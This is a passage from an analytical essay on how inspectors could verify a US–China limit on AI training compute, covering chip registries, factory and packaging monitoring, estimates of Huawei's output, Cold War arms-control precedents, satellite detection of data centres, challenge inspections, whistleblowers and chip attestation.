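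*How to Catch a GPU* argues that if the factory controls succeed, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins, because no new chips can reach a hidden site. An incomplete first declaration therefore does the most harm in the early years, since hidden chips age and a secret data centre that can't replace them slowly falls behind.

Inspectors could pick registry entries at random and ask to see those chips. If 1% of the entries were false, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one, almost regardless of the registry's size. But in a registry of two million chips, 1% is 20,000, which is a large cluster. Catching a false 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 checks. Sampling can detect that chips have gone missing from the registry's sites, but to find chips that were never registered, inspectors would depend on the factories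 and on searches for undeclared sites.

### Nvidia's suppliers and Huawei's

*How to Catch a GPU* argues for monitoring factories because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced logic, the silicon that does the arithmetic, and dominates the packaging that joins logic to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data quickly. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore follow every chip from fabrication to installation, and governments could halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. According to the paper, a secret factory is infeasible for now because a plant that makes such chips is too large and complex.

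Huawei's chips also pass through few factories, but nearly all of them are now in China.

| Stage | Nvidia's suppliers | Huawei's suppliers | Records outside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | TSMC | SMIC, factories linked to Huawei; earlier TSMC | TSMC's past sales; foreign toolmakers' sales |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, XMC; earlier mainly Samsung | Samsung's past sales |
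| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | Chinese companies | Sales of foreign bonding machines |
| Lithography | ASML's newest machines | ASML's older machines | ASML's sales |

Inspectors could watch the gates of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, much as they could watch TSMC's. But China could understate its production with matching false records only from companies under its own authority, while the United States would need such records from companies in Taiwan and South Korea to understate Nvidia's. Other governments also could not halt Chinese production as a last resort, although they could withhold machines and parts. *How to Catch a GPU* explicitly leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

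ASML's monopoly also matters less in China than the argument suggests. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that ASML's older machines can print circuits of the kind Huawei uses, and that China may legally buy them. Sales records for those machines would give only a very high ceiling on Chinese production. SMIC's advanced lines could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if they made nothing else. A die is a single piece of silicon, and each of Huawei's recent accelerators contains two for logic. But much of that capacity goes to phone processors and rival AI chips. Cambricon was aiming for half a million accelerators in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. So an inspector at SMIC would have to know what was on the wafers, the round slices of silicon on which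 factories print many dies at once.

Memory seems better to count because it has been the scarcest part, but inspectors who counted only high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would probably miss half of the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026. The research group Epoch AI estimates that this half, about 750,000 chips, will be a version that probably doesn't use HBM. That version appears to use a slower memory, closer to the kind in phones and laptops, which Chinese factories make in much larger quantities.

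Foreign records are most useful for checking past production. Patel and colleagues found that TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, which Huawei obtained in breach of American export controls, and that China acquired 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, mostly from Samsung. At eight stacks per chip, that memory is enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. If China declared far fewer chips, inspectors could ask what happened to the parts. This check is becoming less useful as Huawei uses up its stock of foreign memory, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026.

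Foreign records will cover the machines in Chinese factories for longer. Besi, the leading maker of machines for one advanced method of joining dies, reports its Chinese sales every quarter. China's share of its sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. The increase suggests expansion but doesn't show which factories have the machines or how many chips they make. Some equipment also reaches China through third countries, and Chinese toolmakers are developing substitutes.

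Trade statistics can also expose discrepancies in shipments between countries, but they don't cover chips that never cross a border, such as those made in China for Chinese data centres. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls this gap consistent with chip smuggling.

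### How many chips China has

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* is a public estimate of who owns the world's AI chips, based on chipmakers' disclosures, analysts' estimates and news of large purchases. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, these data linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. The paper predicts that analysts could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

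These figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch AI uses to compare owners, rather than physical chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei alone shipped about 1.3 million Ascends in 2024 and 2025, and China had also bought many Nvidia chips. If a country's chips are slower than H100s, an inspector has to count more chips than the country's total in H100-equivalents.

The Chinese figure also excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's computing power. Adding that range to the 1.12 million gives a total of between 1.4 million and 2.7 million. The data also show only who owns the chips, and a different company can be using them.

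Estimates of Huawei's own production vary even more widely. McGuire collected several for 2025, including the US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000. For 2026, Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports that the company is targeting up to 1.6 million dies.

| Source | Year | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, cited by McGuire | 2025 | 200,000 | All Chinese AI chips |
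| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | 2025 | 300,000–400,000 | Huawei's AI chips |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | Ascends, including 653,000 of the 910C |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | Ascends |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs, using only Chinese HBM |
| Gulf News | 2026 | Up to 1.6 million | Dies, including stock |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Ascends, using memory of all kinds |

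Some of the disagreement comes from the units. The last two rows differ more than they appear to, because 1.6 million dies make only 800,000 two-die chips. McGuire also cites SemiAnalysis for an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but the firm's September report gives 805,000 for that year and a number close to McGuire's for 2026. Epoch AI takes several of its inputs from SemiAnalysis, so their agreement about 2025 is weaker confirmation than it seems.

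The rest of the spread comes from what analysts assume about memory, stockpiles and yield (the share of parts that work). For example, to calculate Huawei's remaining stock, Epoch AI starts with 13 million memory stacks of 16 gigabytes each and assumes that Huawei received 80% of them. It then subtracts the memory in the chips Huawei has already made, allowing for a loss of one chip in five during packaging. The remainder is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Nobody outside the company knows the real figure, and the same calculation would give 410,000 if Huawei lost one chip in ten, or 150,000 if it lost three in ten.

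Production time adds to the uncertainty. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to make, from first work on the wafer to finished chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. Wafers counted in one year may therefore not become finished chips until the next.

About 48,000 Ascend 910Cs running at 30% utilisation can complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 100 days. The lowest and highest estimates for 2025 differ by about 600,000 chips. If all of those chips were 910Cs, they could carry out 12 such runs at once, or about 45 in a year. At 40% utilisation, they could carry out 17 at once, or about 60 in a year.

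That probably overstates the uncertainty, because Patel and colleagues give good reasons to think the figure of 200,000 is far too low. But even a 10% error in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would represent enough computing power for about five simultaneous training runs, if the newer chips trained with 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation. The range for smuggled chips is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, enough for about 45 runs. So the largest uncertainty in the public count of China's computing power comes from export-controlled foreign chips, not Huawei's.

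Outsiders made these errors without ever entering a Chinese factory, and inspections should reduce them a great deal. How accurate the count must be depends on the treaty's compute limit. Under the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty, a forbidden run would need only about 480 of the 910C chips for 100 days. That is 0.06% of a year's production at the 2025 rate, and a count of factory output is unlikely to be that accurate.

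### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

American and Soviet inspectors began watching each other's missile factories in July 1988, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty banned a class of ground-launched missiles that included the Soviet SS-20. But the Soviet factory at Votkinsk, which had assembled the SS-20, was still assembling a permitted missile, the SS-25. The two missiles had similar first stages, canisters and railcars. The clearest difference was inside the canister, where the second stage of the SS-20 was 2.87 metres long and that of the SS-25 was 3.07 metres.

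The United States made no missile that resembled a banned one, but for reciprocity it offered a plant at Magna, Utah, for monitoring. The plant had produced rocket motors for the American Pershing II until 1987. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an official history, each side could station up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant, day and night, for up to 13 years. The inspectors could watch the gates and patrol the fence but not go inside.

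Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the Magna plant each week, and the Soviet inspectors watched all those that left. The work was manageable because they had to measure cargo only if it was at least as large as the first stage of a Pershing II missile, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. They used a tape measure and a fixed rod, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

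At Votkinsk, the Americans needed more than a tape measure because the missile's second stage, which they had to measure, was sealed inside a canister. They brought CargoScan, an X-ray machine that measured the stage while a cable pulled the railcar through. They could also choose eight missiles a year and have the canisters opened.

It took nearly 21 months to get CargoScan working. The two governments agreed on detailed procedures in a memorandum in December 1989, but two months later Soviet officials raised objections about the storage of magnetic tapes, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. On 1 March 1990 they refused to let a missile through the scanner. Its railcar waited in an American-monitored building until 9 March, when the Soviets removed it and sent out two more without a scan. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze.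 Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes that addressed the Soviet concerns, and by the end of the month the machine was scanning railcars, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

During the dispute, the Americans still measured the railcars by hand and had the first canister opened under their separate right to look inside. An AI agreement would need similar backup methods at the factory gate, because inspectors who bring unfamiliar equipment to a Chinese plant can expect long arguments about how it works and what it records.

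### Serial numbers under START I

The START I treaty of 1991 extended this approach from the factory gate to a missile's whole life. Before signing, the two countries exchanged lists of the numbers, types, locations and technical characteristics of their weapons. Starting 45 days after the treaty took effect, inspectors had four months to check the lists at each declared site.

The rules were strictest for mobile missiles, which are the easiest to hide. As the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) explains, inspectors counted them as they left the assembly plant, and each had a serial number in a shared database. A state had to give at least 24 hours' notice before moving a mobile launcher and its missile to another base, and confirm their arrival within 48 hours. It also had to destroy retired missiles by agreed methods and report roughly where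 and when it lost any weapon in an accident.

The serial numbers required no common technology. Under the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 6 to the Inspection Protocol*, the inspected state applied the number "using its own technology", and the inspectors had the right to read it. A new missile had one number on its first stage and another on its canister. The database linked the two, so inspectors could usually identify a missile without opening anything. When they found a missile at a base, they could check whether it was listed there in the database.

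The verification system under the START I treaty could not fully establish how many missiles the Soviet Union had built before the treaty. American officials worried that some remained hidden, and the Congressional Research Service concludes that the system would have made a determined effort to build and hide extra missiles harder and riskier but would not have stopped it. The worry faded over 15 years of inspections, partly because any hidden missile would by then have been old and probably badly maintained. Undeclared chips would lose their value sooner than missiles, provided that inspectors controlled new production.

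Neither treaty required the two sides' missiles to be alike. Inspectors needed only an agreed description of each controlled item and a checkpoint that the item had to pass through.

### Chips at the factory gate

Choosing where to count chips is harder. Missile inspectors could ignore any vehicle too small to hold a missile stage, but an AI chip fits in a coat pocket. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of the size used in the 910C, and a standard factory box holds 25 wafers. If none of the dies were defective, 48 boxes would hold enough for a 100-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

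Bare dies are useless, though, until a packaging plant joins them to memory. That plant is probably the best place to count chips, because each chip first becomes a separate, finished object there. The maker could engrave a number on the package, and the registry could link it to a second number on the outside of the server, as START I linked a missile to its canister. Inspectors could then check a data centre without taking machines apart. A state that supplies its own list might use one number twice, as critics of New START, which replaced START I, pointed out. Inspectors could reduce that risk by recording numbers themselves as chips leave the plant and by checking several sites on the same day.

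The Soviet Union made dozens of mobile missiles a year, whereas Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 amounts to more than 4,000 Ascend chips a day. Inspectors can handle such numbers with scanners and sampling, but small discrepancies look normal in counts this large. If 3% of two million chips failed, the registry would have to account for 60,000 failed chips a year. A state that reported that many failures when most of the chips still worked could equip a forbidden training run with the working ones. Inspectors would therefore need to watch failed chips being destroyed, as they did with missiles, rather than accept a list.

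Factories could also hide chips by overstating how many dies are faulty. Suppose a plant starts four million dies a year and reports that half are faulty, when the true share is 45%. It could divert 200,000 good dies, enough for 100,000 Ascend 950s and more than three simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors could prevent this by counting the rejected dies as well as the good ones, but the two counts would reveal the plant's yield. Chipmakers guard that number closely, and it would help American officials decide which machines to keep from China. When Huawei announced its new chips, it did not even say which factory made them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Ascend roadmap backed by in-house HBM*.

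The INF Treaty's rule that inspectors stay outside the plant would keep the manufacturing process secret but not the yield. An international inspectorate could perhaps hold the detailed figures and tell the other government only whether they balance, but China would have to trust the inspectorate's staff to keep the figures secret.

Chinese inspectors would have plenty of company records on Nvidia's production to consult, but the main factories are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. Taiwan's government would be reluctant to admit Chinese officials to its most valuable plants. As a partial substitute, China could count American chips where they enter the United States or where companies install them in servers. The INF Treaty offers a precedent, since the plant that Soviet inspectors monitored in Magna, Utah, did not have to be equivalent to the one that Americans monitored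 in the Soviet Union. The chips that Nvidia sells outside the United States would need separate checks.

The first declaration may be the hardest step politically. A complete Chinese list would include smuggled Nvidia chips and Ascend chips that contain illegally obtained TSMC dies. Declaring them would give Washington evidence against the companies that bought and supplied them. Owners would therefore have good reason to leave out these chips, which outsiders find hardest to count. Negotiators could offer an amnesty for everything declared by a certain date, but Washington would then have to let China keep hardware it was never supposed to have.

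## Finding data centres that were never declared

Chips that a state left out of its first declaration won't be in the registry, so an inspecting state that suspects an omission has to look for the building that houses them. Accelerators turn almost all their electricity into heat, whether they come from Nvidia or Huawei, so a large data centre needs heavy power lines and a lot of cooling machinery, much of it outdoors where satellites can photograph it. The people who build and run the data centre can also reveal that it exists.

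### Cooling fans, generators and substations

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group compiles its public database of AI data centres, lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories in satellite images: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts can also estimate a site's power from its cooling by counting the units, measuring the fans and applying a formula fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At a Google data centre in Omaha, they saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which implied 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Epoch AI expects four out of five power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors are larger when analysts mistake one kind of cooler for another, as they first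 did at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin.

The method works equally well on a site full of Huawei chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a campus in Inner Mongolia that probably runs on Ascend 910B and 910C processors. Analysts concluded that its first building was operating by June 2025, partly because of coloured streaks on the cooling fans. Turning blades leave these streaks because many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment. In March 2026 the analysts saw what looked like water vapour above that building's towers, while a second building had a crane overhead and no vapour. By May the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked outside. The analysts needed to know about Ascend chips only to convert the site's power into computing capacity.

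Infrared images can add evidence that a site is in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips run constantly. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images, released a 3.5-metre-resolution image showing activity at a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas. The site belongs to a bitcoin-mining company, but an observer could not tell from the heat alone what its computers were computing.

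Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can tell AI data centres from others. Epoch AI made that distinction at Horinger, where two of the three zones have the amount of cooling that AI chips need and the third does not. Heavy cooling would rule out an ordinary office data centre, but it probably wouldn't rule out a bitcoin mine.

Satellites are also better at watching a known site than at finding a new one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Images have revealed discrepancies at two sites that analysts already knew about. In April 2025 a developer in the United Arab Emirates announced that the steel structures of its new data centre were complete, but a satellite image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. In Memphis, photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at a site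 where xAI had been offered permits for 15.

Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%. *How to Catch a GPU* had put the share at 15%. This growth is weak evidence that hidden sites can be found, because Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from company announcements, news or other databases before it studies the images. Globaia's *The Build-out* counts only three Chinese sites among the 86 then in the database and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and more analysts, but they too would have to find hidden sites without a public announcement to start from.

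### The ten-megawatt limit

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, estimates that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 MW, enough power for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The estimate relies on a classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are weak evidence for the exact limit, and the paper acknowledges that the limit comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. A national search would also produce false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a country with five million candidate buildings would have 5,000 false leads.

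There is a physical reason to expect a limit somewhere near 10 MW, because cooling equipment becomes less distinctive as a site shrinks.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling outside | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Very large commercial buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
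| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A data centre with 10,000 H100s can fit into about 2,000 square metres, and cooling towers look odd beside such a small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A site with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and has nothing unusual on the outside.

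Electricity records become less useful as data centres get smaller. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, though it probably misses some in China. But millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as a 0.1 MW data centre. Data centres draw steady power day and night, but so do smelters, cold stores and bitcoin mines. Inspectors would also need the utility's cooperation. State-owned companies run China's grid, so the records would come from the government under inspection.

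Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as the computing needed for a violation falls, finding hidden capacity will become unworkable before the other parts of enforcement do. Inspectors at declared sites monitor each chip individually, so a lower threshold makes their work more expensive but still feasible. Factory controls also remain workable, because even a small chip factory is larger and easier to find than the data centres it might supply. Inspectors looking for hidden sites, however, must check more buildings and detect fainter signals.

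The 10 MW limit already leaves room for serious violations. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, 10,000 H100s could do 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, about ten times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, and could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in less than ten months. Satellites alone therefore can't reliably enforce a training limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. They would be almost useless for enforcing MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, because 16 H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as ten American homes. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as MIRI's draft assumes, a violation that takes a 100 MW site today would need only a 10 MW site in about two years.

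These estimates assume that the owner doesn't try to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if the owner did, nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. Ownership data leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which gives only a loose upper bound on the number hidden. A state that hides a large site has to disguise its power supply, heat and construction work for years, and one mistake could expose it. Vibration or noise sensors could help confirm a suspected underground site, but they have to be nearby, so they can't be used to search a whole country.

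### Why inefficient chips are easier to see

A less efficient chip needs more power for the same computation, which makes a hidden data centre larger and hotter. Epoch AI estimates that the Horinger campus has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of IT power (power for the computers, excluding cooling). That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists 1.112 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW for SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, which uses Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips. That is 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Horinger has 7% of the Memphis site's computing capacity, as Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes, but uses 18% as much power.

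At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, a 100-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 29,000 H100-equivalents. These would draw about 61 MW at Horinger's efficiency and 25 MW at Colossus 2's. At Huawei's reported 30% utilisation, the run would draw 82 MW at Horinger's efficiency.

| System | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent | Power for the run | H100-equivalents that fit under 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
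| Horinger (Ascend 910B and 910C) | 2.1 | 61 MW | 4,800 |
| VNET's Ulanqab campus (Ascend 910C) | 1.8 | 52 MW | 5,600 |
| Colossus 2 (Nvidia B200 and B300) | 0.85 | 25 MW | 11,800 |
| Nvidia Rubin, if the company's claim holds | 0.16 | 4.6 MW | 63,000 |
| Horinger's planned Ascend 950 building | 3.6 | 107 MW | 2,700 |

The second row comes from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, which describes another campus in Inner Mongolia. The Chinese figures are less certain than the American ones because Epoch AI estimates much of the Chinese capacity from power and assumed chip efficiency, so the ratios partly reflect its assumptions. For Colossus 2, a company filing gives both chip numbers and power.

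Nvidia's Rubin chips would remove much of this visibility. According to Epoch AI, the company claims that they deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. If that held for training, the same run would need 4.6 MW, less than half the 10 MW that satellites can reliably detect. Companies choose favourable tests for such claims, but even a 2.5-fold gain would bring the run down to 10 MW. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve the power again.

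Epoch AI projects that, in 2028, the building for Huawei's next-generation Ascend 950 chips at Horinger will add 37,000 H100-equivalents for 135 MW, which would make it less efficient than the buildings already there. The 950's 8-bit mode would narrow the difference for a developer who trained with it.

Because the two countries use different hardware, China would have more trouble finding a secret American data centre than the United States would have finding a Chinese one of the same capacity, if the Chinese one used Chinese chips. A Chinese violator would have good reason to use smuggled Nvidia chips instead. Those are already the hardest chips to count, and a data centre using them would also be harder to find from space than one using Ascend chips.

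### What satellites settled in the Cold War

The Soviet Union long regarded foreign inspectors as spies, and in 1955 it rejected President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal for mutual surveillance flights. The SALT I accords of 1972 avoided the need for inspectors by relying on "national technical means", which are a state's own remote monitoring systems, mainly satellites. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately conceal things in ways that impeded it. The promise about concealment did not require either side to change its existing construction practices.

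That exception soon caused arguments. From 1973, American crews upgraded Minuteman missile silos under prefabricated shelters of about 250 square metres. The United States said the shelters kept out the weather, while the Soviet Union said they hid the work from satellites. After discussions in a joint commission, the United States cut the shelters' size by almost half in 1977. The United States also complained in 1974 that Soviet concealment was increasing, but concluded in early 1975 that the increase had stopped. The two sides also argued over the encryption of radio signals from missile tests.

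An AI agreement could include the same two promises, but negotiators would have to decide what counts as concealment. Chinese builders often put substations under a roof, and Amazon's standard data centres can house tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Builders have ordinary commercial reasons for both designs, so an exception like SALT's would permit them. The agreement could allow existing buildings like these if their owners declared them, and require visible cooling and power equipment on new ones.

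Satellites that could count silos could not always show what a building was for. In 1983, within a few years of the start of construction, they revealed a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, part of SALT I, allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward, and this one was far inland. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. American members of Congress visited the unfinished site in 1987, but the dispute over its purpose lasted until 1989, when the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

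By the 1980s satellites could no longer verify everything that negotiators wanted to limit. Some missiles moved on trucks, cruise missiles were small enough to store in ordinary buildings, and the INF Treaty was to ban missiles as well as their launchers. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet Union dropped its objection to inspectors, first for military exercises in 1986 and then for missile sites in the 1987 INF Treaty. The treaty still used satellites as well. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of the missile shelters at an SS-25 base and bring the missiles into the open within six hours for satellites to observe.

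### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection lets one state demand access to a site the other has not declared. During the INF talks, the United States initially wanted the right to inspect any suspicious site. When the Soviets accepted the idea, American intelligence agencies and defence companies realised that Soviet inspectors could demand entry to buildings in the United States, including theirs, and the final treaty limited inspections to listed sites.

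Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a member can request an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. That state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country and can delay entry to the site for up to 108 hours after that. During the delay, inspectors can watch vehicles leaving the site. The state can also cover sensitive equipment and restrict which rooms inspectors see. No member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because states feared making a false accusation or facing a request in return.

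Challenge inspections would suit the search for data centres because they require no knowledge of the chips. Scher and colleagues point out that a data centre is immediately recognisable from the inside. Even if the inspected state covered the chips and switched off every screen, inspectors would still see the racks, power supply and cooling. Four and a half days might be enough to empty a very small site, but not to remove the electrical and cooling equipment from a large one. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include such inspections.

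Inspectors need a specific place to visit, and even then a state can turn them away. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two undeclared sites at Yongbyon, in North Korea, based partly on American satellite images. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

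People who work at a hidden data centre may reveal it even if it is too small to recognise in satellite images. Baker and colleagues rank such human sources above satellite images, which they treat only as a supplement to their six layers. But smaller sites employ fewer people, so this evidence also becomes scarcer as violations require less computing.

Suppose 500 people know about a secret site and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report that year is 92%. The chance falls to 22% if only 50 people know, or if 500 know but each is a tenth as likely to report it. A state can therefore protect a secret by frightening its staff or selecting them carefully, as well as by keeping their number small.

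The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how much a single informed witness can reveal. It employed tens of thousands of people in violation of a treaty that the Soviet Union had signed in 1972, yet Western governments understood its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. He gave them more information than they had obtained from years of satellite images.

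*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes secure and anonymous reporting channels. It also proposes that world leaders publicly state that secret AI work is a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. Intelligence agencies would first identify the people and organisations most likely to do forbidden research. They could then search financial records for chip rentals and hiring, and interview researchers and those close to them. The paper also suggests sting operations to catch people willing to join a secret project. A government could use all these methods at home, but a foreign agency that tried a sting on Chinese or American researchers would be committing espionage and could endanger the talks that produced the agreement.

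Witnesses face different risks in China and the United States. Chinese law defines state secrets broadly, and passing them to foreigners can bring a life sentence or, in the gravest cases, death. American employees have independent courts and a free press, so a secret commercial data centre would be more likely to leak in the United States. A secret government data centre might not be, because giving classified information to foreign inspectors is a crime there too. The physicist Joseph Rotblat proposed that a nuclear disarmament treaty address this by obliging every member to pass a law making it a citizen's right and duty to report violations to an international body. No major arms control treaty has included such a requirement, and witnesses would still have to trust their government to obey its own law.

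Interviews have a similar weakness. Inspectors can check several people's accounts for contradictions, but only if those people speak freely. In 2002 and 2003, United Nations inspectors had the right to question Iraqi scientists in private, yet many insisted on having a witness or a tape recorder present. Better lie detection might help, although Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse it.

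Witnesses can also be wrong or lie. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* takes past searches for secret weapons programmes as a possible model and cites the British government's 2004 review of intelligence on such weapons. That review cast doubt on a high proportion of Britain's human sources in Iraq. An unsupported accusation is therefore weak evidence of a violation, but it can be valuable if the witness identifies a building. Analysts can then examine years of stored satellite images of the site, and the inspecting state can request a challenge inspection there.

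## Relying on security features inside the other side's chips

Inspectors who enter a building can confirm that it contains accelerators, but they can't see what the accelerators have been computing. The chips could supply some of that information, because many contain circuits that identify the chip and record which software it runs. Baker and colleagues expect that these features could eventually leave a smaller margin of error than any other check.

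### How attestation works

Attestation relies on digital signatures. Only the holder of a private key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. On Nvidia's H100, the process has five steps:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia gives each chip its own private key, which should never leave the chip. Nvidia also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine H100.
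2. When the chip starts, it runs a small program that nobody can alter after manufacture. This program checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware and stops if the signature is wrong, a procedure called secure boot. The key and the unalterable program are the chip's root of trust.
3. The chip measures its software by computing a hash, which is a short number that changes completely if a single bit of the software changes.
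4. The inspector sends the chip a random number. The chip signs a report that contains this number and the measurements, so the owner can't pass off an old report as a new one.
5. The inspector checks the report against the chip's certificate, the certificate against Nvidia's root key, and the measurements against the values Nvidia has published for approved firmware.

Many systems combine the measurements into one running value. If the value so far is M and the next program is p, the new value is H(M, H(p)), where H is the hash function. A program that starts later can't remove an earlier program from this record, because that would require running the hash function backwards.

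The report identifies the chip's firmware but not the model the chip is training. Firmware that passed the check could then record every program and model it loaded, but Baker and colleagues list this step as an unsolved problem because a developer could disguise the code or the location of the data.

### Location checks, usage meters and licences

The same private key can help show where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply that takes 5 milliseconds must come from within 500 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away. An owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away but can't make it seem closer.

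Tim Fist, a former engineer cited by TechSpot, says the method can identify the country a chip is in. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated it on H100s. Knowing the country is enough to catch a chip smuggled from Singapore to China, but a treaty inspector would need to know which Chinese data centre a chip is in. The Horinger and Ulanqab campuses are little more than 100 kilometres apart, which changes the response time by about a millisecond, and ordinary network delays can be longer than that. Inspectors could locate chips more precisely by putting their own server inside each declared site, provided the chips sign quickly and predictably.

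A usage meter is a protected counter that records how many operations a chip has performed or how many hours it has run. The chip signs and reports the count. With an offline licence, the chip also accepts a signed permission for a certain amount of work and stops or slows down when it has used that up, without needing an internet connection. A licence for 10²¹ FLOP would let an H100 run for 29 days at 40% utilisation. Similarly, Intel has sold server processors with extra functions that customers switch on by loading a signed licence.

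Firmware limits of this kind have failed before. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast one of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, and within weeks it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. The following year, hackers stole two of the company's software-signing certificates, and criminals used them to sign malware.

### What a signature proves when a rival company makes the chip

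The owner of an H100 in China may want to deceive an American inspector, but Nvidia has no reason to help. Huawei, however, handles every step of the attestation for its Ascend chips, and it is under the authority of the state being inspected.

| Part of the process | How Huawei could help China cheat |
|---|---|
| Private key | Keep a copy and sign reports on an ordinary computer |
| Certificate | Issue one for a chip that doesn't exist |
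| Secure boot | Sign a second version of the firmware that hides some work |
| Measurement | Build a circuit that reports the approved value whatever is running |
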